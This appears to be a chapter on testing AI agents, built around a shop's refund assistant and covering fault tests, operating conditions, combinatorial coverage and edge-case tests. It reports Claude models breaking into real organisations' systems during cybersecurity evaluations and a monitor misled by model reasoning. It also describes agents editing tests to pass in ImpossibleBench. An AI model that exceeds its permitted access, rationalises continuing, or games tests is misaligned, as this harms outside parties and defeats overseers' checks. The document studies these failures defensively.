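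Choosing a larger model may not make an agent more resistant to tool faults. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, compared two sizes of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. The larger model still completed 91% of its runs under faults, so a team that counted only completed runs would have missed most of the damage. The drop was so large partly because many of the faults were permanent, and no agent can do its job properly with a tool that never recovers. Two sizes of one model are also weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

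A fault test can mislead if the fault never occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the researchers attached some faults to a particular tool, and two of these occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials. Suppose a fault occurs in 71 of 100 trials and the agent copes with 40 of them. If it also passes the 29 trials without the fault, it scores 69%, even though it coped with only 56% of the faults that occurred. The test software therefore has to log whether each fault occurred.

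*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but differ in whether the agent later saw information that contradicted the error. Suppose the assistant reads a stale record and pays a second refund. If the payment service had returned a warning that the order was already refunded, the assistant ignored good evidence, and the shop should improve the assistant. If no warning was available, the shop needs to give the assistant a better data source.

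### The Claude cybersecurity tests

Test environments also rest on assumptions, and in 2026 a false one caused harm. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, built by another company, Irregular, in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet.

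Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of the open connection. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copying users' data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

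Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got out of a test environment. For this review, Anthropic wrongly assumed that it had identified every run with possible internet access. In August it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

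In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values. It said that the prompts stated Claude was in a simulation, so Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, withdrew much of this explanation. The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

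In one experiment behind the revision, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its original run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the models' faults as biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 particularly poorly, because that model recognised that the company was real and assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to attack.

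The revised account is more convincing because it checks the model's output against other evidence, but it is still a company's account of its own models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic's pre-release audit had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tested for it in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such exercises to its audit.

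### Checks that would have caught the error

The most direct check is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the exercise starts, and to stop if any connection succeeds. The check has to cover every machine, because the internal research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack. A test from the model's starting point alone could have passed. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

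Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for checking the test environment beforehand. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including even one. The open connection was there whether or not a model used it, so a direct check could have found it.

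Irregular could also have looked for real websites that shared a name with its fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to a human mistake in the original name check, but also notes that new websites appear all the time and promises to repeat the check before each run. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that repeating the check helps only if the website appeared after Irregular had designed the test. He also complained that the company gave no dates, named owners or criteria for judging its promised improvements, most of which an assumption register would have required.

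Irregular reasonably argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. For those tests, the team would have to list the addresses that the model may reach and confirm that no others respond.

Other failed assumptions made the incidents more likely. The research model's target was set to switch itself off after 24 hours, and when it did, the model looked for new targets. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable, but this one was solvable when it started. Comparing the target's time limit with the length of the run would have revealed the problem. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work, and the model tried seven more times. Testing the command once beforehand could have revealed the fault.

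Anthropic also recommends replacing "You do not have internet access", a claim about the environment that was false, with the instruction "You should not access the internet". A model may disobey the instruction, but it still makes sense if a mistake in the network settings leaves the connection open.

Monitoring can stop a run that has already gone wrong, provided the monitor does not rely on the same false assumption as the model. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. For the same reason, the shop's supervisor should check the order and payment records before approving a large refund.

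## Describing operating conditions and measuring how much of them is tested

A shop with an accurate order database and a sealed test environment can still test its refund assistant on too few situations. To check, the team needs a written description of the conditions in which the assistant should work and a way to measure how much of it the tests cover. Engineers have developed both furthest for automated driving.

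### Operational design domains

The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the specific conditions in which a driving system should function. These conditions can concern place, time, the surroundings or the vehicle itself. For example, the ODD of a motorway system might be dry, divided motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h.

Another standard, ISO 34503, sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as wind and fog) and moving elements. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns this scheme into a template whose entries a program can check. In the template, lane width has a default value and must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The side of the road to drive on has no default, so engineers must specify it.

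An operational design domain (ODD) can be restrictive, covering only listed conditions, or permissive, covering everything except listed exclusions. The choice matters for conditions nobody thought of. For example, if wildfire smoke isn't listed, a self-driving car can drive into it under a permissive ODD but not under a restrictive one. A restrictive ODD also suits an assistant that pays out money, although staff then have to handle more cases.

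People can still use a system outside its documented operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448 gives the example of a driver who switches on a motorway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. The standard classes this as misuse, but manufacturers still have to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee.

### Operating conditions for the refund assistant

Language-model agents have no widely used equivalent of ISO 34503, so the shop has to choose its own headings.

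| Condition | The assistant should work when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The customer has logged in and placed the order | It asks the customer to log in |
| Languages | The customer writes English, Spanish, French or a mixture | It passes the case to staff |
| Tools | The order search and the payment service both respond | It pays nothing and passes the case to staff |
| Permissions | Refunds on the order total $200 or less | It asks a supervisor |
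| Task length | The conversation concerns one order and has at most 30 messages | It passes the case to staff |

The last column matters more for a language model than for most software. A customer who writes in Portuguese will probably get a fluent reply, so nothing will look wrong even though the conversation is outside the operating conditions. Ordinary software outside the model should check as many rows as it can. It can easily count messages, but it needs another model to recognise a language, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

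*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's test coverage in five dimensions, including its tools and the language models it is supposed to run on. It combines the five scores with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, so a zero in any dimension makes the total zero. This works well for complete gaps but penalizes partial ones too lightly. A team that covers four dimensions fully and tests only half of its intended models would score 0.87, so the five separate scores are more useful than the total.

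### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. In one of its examples, a car brakes on a motorway because its emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Here is the same division for the refund assistant.

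| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A $60 refund for a wrong size | A second request on the same day, before the database updates |
| Unknown | Unusual requests that the assistant would handle correctly | Failures that nobody has found yet |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) states that verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios and validation on unknown unsafe ones. Discovering a failure moves a scenario from unknown to known, and fixing the failure moves it from unsafe to safe. Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios that remain, so evidence about them has to be indirect. ISO's examples include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

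Some customers will lie to get money, so deliberate abuse is an ordinary part of the assistant's operating conditions. The shop therefore should not copy the scope of ISO 21448, which leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and the older standard on faults, ISO 26262, to AI components. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements to maintenance. Developers define the range of inputs that the component will receive and use that range to work out what the data must contain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses completeness and independence, two of the properties of the data that developers then have to check.

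ISO/PAS 8800 contains few detailed requirements because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and fast-changing for them, so each project has to build its own safety argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. That translation takes work even for a shop whose AI assistant issues refunds. If the owner will accept losing $500 a month to wrong refunds that average $50 each, the assistant can make at most ten a month. With 50,000 conversations a month, that is one wrong refund per 5,000 conversations.

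### Covering pairs of conditions

After listing the conditions, the team still has to decide which of them to test together. Suppose it picks six factors that could affect a refund and gives each four values. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations, but only 240 pairs of values from different factors (15 pairs of factors × 16 pairs of values for each). A pairwise test set includes each of these 240 pairs at least once.

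Each test has six values and so contains 15 pairs. Covering all 240 pairs therefore takes at least 16 tests, and 16 would be enough only if no pair occurred twice. With six factors, this is impossible. Each value would have to appear in exactly four of the 16 tests, so any one test would share each of its six values with three others. Those 18 others would all have to be different, because two tests with two values in common would repeat a pair. But there are only 15 other tests, so the shop needs at least 17 in total.

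A program can build the set by repeatedly adding the test that contains the most new pairs. The first four rows below also list all the values.

| Test | Language | Payment | Reason | Claim covers | Amount | Earlier request | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Card | Wrong size | Whole order | Under $50 | None | 15 |
| 2 | Spanish | Gift card | Damaged | One item | $50 to $199.99 | Paid today | 15 |
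| 3 | French | Half card, half gift card | Changed mind | Several items | Exactly $200 | Paid last month | 15 |
| 4 | Mixture | Instalments | Never arrived | Part of a set | Over $200 | Refused | 15 |
| 5 | English | Gift card | Changed mind | Part of a set | Under $50 | Paid today | 13 |

By the fifth test, every value has appeared once. The program has to take six values from four earlier tests, so some pairs must repeat. Test 5 repeats two: English with an amount under $50, and a gift card with a refund paid today. The program adds tests until every pair has appeared, which usually takes a few more tests than the minimum. Engineers call the result a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that produce one, including ACTS and PICT.

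Every pairwise set for these factors includes a claim for one item from an order paid half by gift card, the combination that made the assistant refund too much. A set of 20 tests would probably miss a failure that also required an earlier refund on the same day, because it can contain at most 400 (31%) of the six factors' 1,280 combinations of three values.

A test can also include a pair without testing it. Suppose French and instalments occur together only in a test with an amount over $200. The assistant passes the case to a supervisor and never works out the refund, yet the pair counts as covered. The team should check that each pair occurs in at least one test where the assistant has to complete the refund itself.

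### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Pairwise testing works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In an earlier study of US medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the 109 software flaws whose reports gave enough detail, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions at once. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

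Testing pairs of values was less effective for the planning software on a NASA spacecraft. It caught over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. It adds that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

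For the refund assistant, covering every combination of values for any four factors takes at least 4⁴ = 256 tests. The shop could run all 4,096 combinations if a program can grade them. Covering arrays save more tests when there are many factors. A system with 20 inputs and ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that a few tens of thousands of tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

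The counts of how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure come from failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions is harder to reproduce, so it is less likely to be included. More than two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. This warning is relevant to conversational systems because a conversation is a sequence of events.

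### Do combinations work for machine learning?

Kuhn and colleagues reviewed studies of ordinary software, where a fault usually appears whenever its conditions are present. A model's mistakes may also depend on details that nobody listed, such as the exact wording of a complaint.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured what pairwise sets miss when a model answers questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested four models on 1,500 questions under all 400 combinations of a picture change and a question change. For two Qwen models, they selected the questions that passed under each change alone. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed.

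Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing just 25 joint tests per question.

| How they chose the 25 tests | Affected questions found on the Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% to 44% |
| Pairwise sets | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Conditions that had made other models fail | About 80% |

Pairwise sets beat random choice but left over 40% of the vulnerable questions undiscovered. They cover every pair of values among four factors (the two types of change and their two strengths), but the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four. The models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the best method in the table is easy to copy. When the shop changes its language model, it can start by testing the combinations on which the old one failed.

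Counting combinations also helps compare datasets. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues propose measuring the share of one dataset's combinations that are missing from another. If last month's customers produced 200 of the 240 pairs, and 30 of those never occur in the shop's tests, the measure is 15%. Unlike the total variation distance, this measure would reveal that the tests contained no partial return of a gift-card order.

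The evidence that such measures predict errors is still thin. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) says its results refute critics who found no correlation between coverage and test error. But the experiments used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, which is far simpler than customers' messages.

### Scenario coverage

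A scenario describes events in order, so it can represent failures that a list of values cannot. For example, a customer might ask the assistant for a refund, be refused, and then give a different reason. A team lists the scenarios it considers important and checks which ones its tests or recorded data contain.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) applies this to recordings from automated vehicles. Its list contains 95 types of conflict from a US study of human drivers, such as running off the road or turning across another vehicle's path. People label some ten-second clips with the conflicts they show, and a vision-language model learns from these labels and labels more clips. A smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed. This last step makes it practical to check a large fleet's recordings.

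Errors in the labels carry over from each model to the next, so the team has to keep comparing a sample of them with human judgements. The list is also biased towards the ways people get into trouble, and an automated car may fail in ways that human drivers rarely do. A shop that builds its scenarios from complaints about human staff would have the same problem, because few of those complaints would concern an employee who paid the same refund twice after a timeout.

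### Weighting by how often conditions occur

About a quarter of the tests in the pairwise set are in French. If only 2% of real conversations are in French, the set's failure rate will be a poor estimate of the failure rate in use, just as a test set with the wrong mix of refund reasons gives a misleading score.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that tests of AI systems must be representative as well as complete. He proposes dividing the operating conditions into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, then estimating how often each class occurs. The team then draws tests at random in these proportions, or reweights the results of existing tests to match. Reweighting cannot help with a class that has no tests.

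The number of classes grows quickly, and conditions depend on one another. For example, gift cards may be more common among January's returns. Wiesbrock asks the team only for each condition's frequency and a simple description of how conditions influence each other. An algorithm then calculates the joint probabilities. He illustrates this with automated trains and reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough estimates worked much better than combinatorial selection. The comparison is fair for estimating accuracy but does not show which method finds more failures.

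Sampling test cases by how often they occur is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will reach the assistant about five times a month, but a random sample of 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of including it. The shop needs a combinatorial test set to look for failures and a representative one to estimate how often they will happen.

Even a perfectly weighted average can hide a failure that affects one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that is allowed to fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. Its failure rate is far below that limit for light-skinned people but twice the limit for dark-skinned people, and the average still roughly meets the limit. He concludes that the limit has to apply to each group separately.

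### Learning the operating conditions from data

Experts often cannot write down how conditions depend on each other, such as how an aircraft's landing speed should vary with the weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) infer the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded examples. Each acceptable example gives a new situation a score between 0 and 1, which is lower the further the situation is from the example. To combine the scores, the method subtracts each from 1, multiplies the results together, and subtracts the product from 1. If two examples give scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The situation is inside the ODD if the combined score exceeds a threshold.

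The method also uses examples known to be outside the ODD. If one of them scores too high, the program shrinks the reach of nearby examples until its score is low enough. This lets the boundary follow an irregular shape, whereas an outer boundary around all the acceptable examples could enclose a dangerous region in the middle.

Christensen and colleagues designed the method for continuous measurements, such as speed and altitude, so it does not transfer directly to languages or payment methods. The method also does not determine which examples are acceptable. If the shop fed in every conversation its staff handled last year, the result would show what customers had asked for, not what an AI assistant can do safely.

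### Neuron coverage

All of these measures describe a model's inputs. The 2017 paper DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, which measures activity inside the model. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each produce a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 800 of 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold during testing, neuron coverage is 80%, whether each did so once or in every test. The idea comes from statement coverage in ordinary software, which is the share of a program's instructions that the tests run.

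Neuron coverage is only weakly analogous to code coverage. Tests cannot reveal a bug in an instruction they never run, but a neuron usually contributes to many outputs, so activating it once shows little about its effect on the others. Experiments in 2020 cast doubt on whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation of this kind and note that raising coverage may not help detect defects, so they judge a test set by the failures it exposes.

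Researchers have also proposed finer measures, such as how strongly each neuron responds or which neurons respond together. Wiesbrock accepts that tests based on a network's structure can point to systematic errors, but says they do not show how well the system will work where it is meant to be used. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, similarly doubt that even perfect structural coverage would reveal how a system responds to rare inputs. The shop also cannot use neuron coverage if its supplier gives it no access to the model's internals.

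### What a coverage figure means

Coverage is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as the part of the input space where nobody has shown the software works. But their number alone is a poor estimate of risk, because 20 untested pairs could affect no customers or a thousand a month. The shop can improve the estimate by counting how many of last month's conversations contained an untested pair.

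An assistant can still fail under a condition that has been tested. If it fails one time in five under that condition, it will pass a single test 80% of the time. The grader can also be wrong and pass a bad refund, and the condition will still count as covered.

The coverage figure also depends on a list that the team controls. Tests without French miss the 20 pairs that contain it, so coverage is at most 220 out of 240, or 92%. The team can reach 100% by adding French tests or deleting French from the list. Deleting it is legitimate only if the shop also removes French from the assistant's operating conditions and sends French-speaking customers to staff.

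## Writing tests for edge cases

Suppose the refund assistant handles 99% of ordinary conversations correctly, but only 50% of those about orders paid in instalments, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall score is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 98%. Of the 50,000 conversations a month, 1,000 concern instalments and 500 of these fail, while the other 49,000 produce 490 failures. Instalment conversations therefore account for just over half of the failures, but handling them as well as the rest would raise the overall score by only about one point.

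A random test set of 200 conversations would contain about four instalment orders. Two of them would fail, along with about two of the other conversations, and few people would see a pattern in four failures.

### Choosing slices

The team would notice the problem if it scored instalment orders as a separate slice. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* recommends drawing slices from requirements, experts, user feedback and expected problems, and setting different standards for different slices. The shop might demand near-perfect results on the simplest refunds and similar results in every language, but accept weaker results on requests that even its staff find hard.

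Small slices produce false alarms. Suppose the team scores 40 slices of 20 conversations each, and the assistant fails 5% of the time on all of them. Each slice has about a 7.5% chance of showing three or more failures, so about three of the 40 will look bad by chance. A bad score on a small slice is a reason to write more tests for that slice before trying to fix the assistant.

Slicing also only works if someone has recorded the property that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87, meaning that it scored a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed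 that many lacked a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Patients with drains made up 80% of the positive test cases, so they dominated the average. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised groups inside a labelled class *hidden stratification*.

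One study compared three ways to find groups of cases where a model performs poorly, including expert labeling and error review. Having experts label likely groups in advance showed that a hip-fracture model found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. The lower figure is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four. Reading the model's errors, as a radiologist did, can reveal groups that nobody expected but may overlook rare ones.

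The researchers also tried to find groups automatically. They clustered images by how similar the model's internal representations of them were, then compared the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at both would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the method barely separated out degenerative joint disease, although the model was much worse at detecting it than at detecting abnormalities overall.

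*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a scanner produces an image. If that variation causes errors, the network's representations may no longer contain enough information to separate the affected images. There is therefore better evidence that hidden groups exist than that software can find them. For the shop, reading a hundred failed conversations next to their order records is a sensible start, because clustering the messages alone could miss a failure that depends on something in the order, such as a second delivery.

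### Models that tie on the test set

Stress tests can also distinguish between models that look equally good. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not determine which of these models developers get.

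Researchers trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

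Ten models that detect eye disease caused by diabetes showed a similar effect. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for skin-condition models. Accuracy within some skin types varied between models, but chance could explain most of the variation.

A stress-test result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If a hospital's supplier retrains a model with the same code and data, it has to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score has not changed. A team can also train several models and keep the one that does best under stress, though it then needs new stress cases for a fair final score. D'Amour and colleagues did not study the choice between two prompts or two suppliers' language models, but the shop has the same reason not to treat equal scores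 as proof that the two options are interchangeable.

### Boundary values

Programmers often write "less than" where they mean "at most", so software tends to fail at the edges of a range. The standard remedy is to test the smallest and largest permitted values, the values next to them, and one in the middle. For the $200 limit, the shop would request $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01. If it accepts returns for 30 days, it would test days 29, 30 and 31.

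Writing such a test may show that the policy is unclear. Somebody has to decide whether the day of delivery counts as day one, and which time zone applies when a customer in Hawaii writes late on the thirtieth day.

Customers also express amounts and dates in ways that make it harder to tell whether a request is within the limits. A request for "$180 plus the $25 delivery charge" goes over the limit, although neither amount does on its own. The tests should therefore include amounts written in words, amounts that need adding up, and dates such as "a month ago yesterday".

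### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability the task requires, such as understanding negation or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. Here is an example of each type for the refund assistant.

| Type | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
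| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | A customer reports a lost parcel in 50 different wordings, and the tracking record confirms the loss | A full refund every time |
| Invariance: a change that should not matter | The same request under a different customer's name | The same refund |
| Directional: a change that should move the result one way | The customer adds that they are keeping one of the three items | A smaller refund |

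Simple tests can reveal failures that don't show up in a held-out score. Ribeiro and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether a text was positive or negative. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out sentences containing a negation, but it misjudged 85% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Today's models are far better at this, so the example is mainly evidence for the testing method.

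The researchers also ran an experiment in which 18 people with experience of language software each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six received a list of capabilities, and six received the list plus a tool that generates many cases from templates.

| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
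| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by 40 but uncovered less than one extra bug per person. The groups were small and participants rated the severity of their own bugs, although another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals. In a separate five-hour session, a Microsoft team used CheckList on a commercial product it had already tested extensively and found many new bugs. That session had no comparison group, so the team might have found some of those bugs in another five hours of testing without CheckList.

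### Metamorphic tests

Invariance and directional tests both belong to a wider family called metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998. A metamorphic test compares the outputs for related inputs, so nobody has to know the right answer to either. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a metamorphic relation has the form:

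Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two inputs x₁ and x₂ to the system under test, f, stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must stand in the relation Rₒ. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two outputs should agree.

A relation can also involve more than two inputs. For the shop, the refunds for returning each item separately should add up to the refund for returning everything. Suppose a customer pays for a $90 order of three $30 items half by card and half by gift card. The faulty assistant refunds the whole $45 card payment when the customer returns one item. Three separate returns, each on a fresh copy of the order, would come to $135, but returning everything should give $90. The test would catch the error even if nobody had worked out how to divide a refund between two payment methods.

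A test that checks whether the refunds for individual items add up to the refund for the whole order cannot detect consistent errors. An assistant that refuses every return would pass, because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The test can also raise false alarms. If the shop refunds the delivery charge only when customers return the whole order, the item refunds should not add up to the whole-order refund.

False alarms are common when the outputs are text. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, turned 36 into programs, and tried them on three language models in about 560,000 test runs. On average, 18% of the tests resulted in a violation. They checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 60% were real errors, which suggests a true failure rate nearer 11%. Some of the false alarms occurred because a paraphrase had changed the meaning, and others because both answers were acceptable.

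When testing an agent, a program can avoid some of this ambiguity by comparing what the agent did instead of what it wrote. *ReliabilityBench* treats two runs as equivalent if both reach the required end state, such as the same confirmed booking. Agents' success rates fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions included rewording, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The benchmark used 20 tasks and two models from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. The shop can still easily make the same kind of comparison by reading amounts from the payment record.

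Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system and track how the failure rate changes over time. Tracking the rate makes false alarms less of a problem. If a relation's failure rate is normally 7% and jumps to 15% after the supplier updates the model, something has probably changed, even if half of the alarms are false.

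### Long and interrupted conversations

A test with one question and one answer misses failures that build up over a conversation. If each of 14 replies had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 14 would be right only 87% of the time. Customers can also change their minds during a long conversation. For example, a customer might mention one order in the second message, switch to another in the tenth, and ask for "the refund" in the twenty-eighth.

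The team can turn this into a metamorphic test by putting the same facts into a four-message conversation and a 28-message one, then checking that the refunds match. The team should also test conversations of 30 and 31 messages, since the assistant must pass any conversation longer than 30 messages to staff.

To test interruptions, the team can list the steps of a refund (find the order, check the policy, pay, update the record, tell the customer) and write one test per step that ends the session right after it. In each test, the customer returns the next day and asks what happened. The assistant passes if the shop has paid no more than once and the assistant's answer matches the payment record. The most dangerous interruption is probably the one after payment but before the record is updated.

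### Tasks the assistant should not complete

Most tests reward an agent for finishing, so they cannot show whether it stops when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act on one version and refuse or ask a question on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

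The best of 17 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 scored below 50%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but anyone whose agent moves money should be concerned that some agents took an irreversible step before noticing a problem. One example is cancelling a flight before discovering that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The benchmark therefore checks the log of actions as well as the final message.

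A pair of tests for the shop could use the same request, "Please refund the blue jacket". In one version the order contains one blue jacket, and the assistant should refund it. In the other it contains two, at $80 and $120, and the assistant should ask which one the customer means. The assistant fails if it refunds a jacket before asking and apologises afterwards, or if it gives a false reason for stopping, which *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) also penalises when it grades refusals.

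A team can automatically create impossible tasks for testing by removing a tool that each task needs. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had three models solve ordinary tasks, identified the tools that every successful run used, and removed them. The nine models they tested wrongly judged between 23.5% and 73.9% of the resulting tasks to be feasible, even though the prompt told them to check feasibility first. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of these errors from 54.6% to 17.5%. A team that copies this design should check that the planner doesn't also stop on feasible tasks.

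Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can help too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 did this 54% of the time, but the rate fell to 9% when it could flag the task for a human and end the attempt. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. The refund assistant can already pass a case to staff, but the team still has to test whether it does so at the right times.

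### Passing every time

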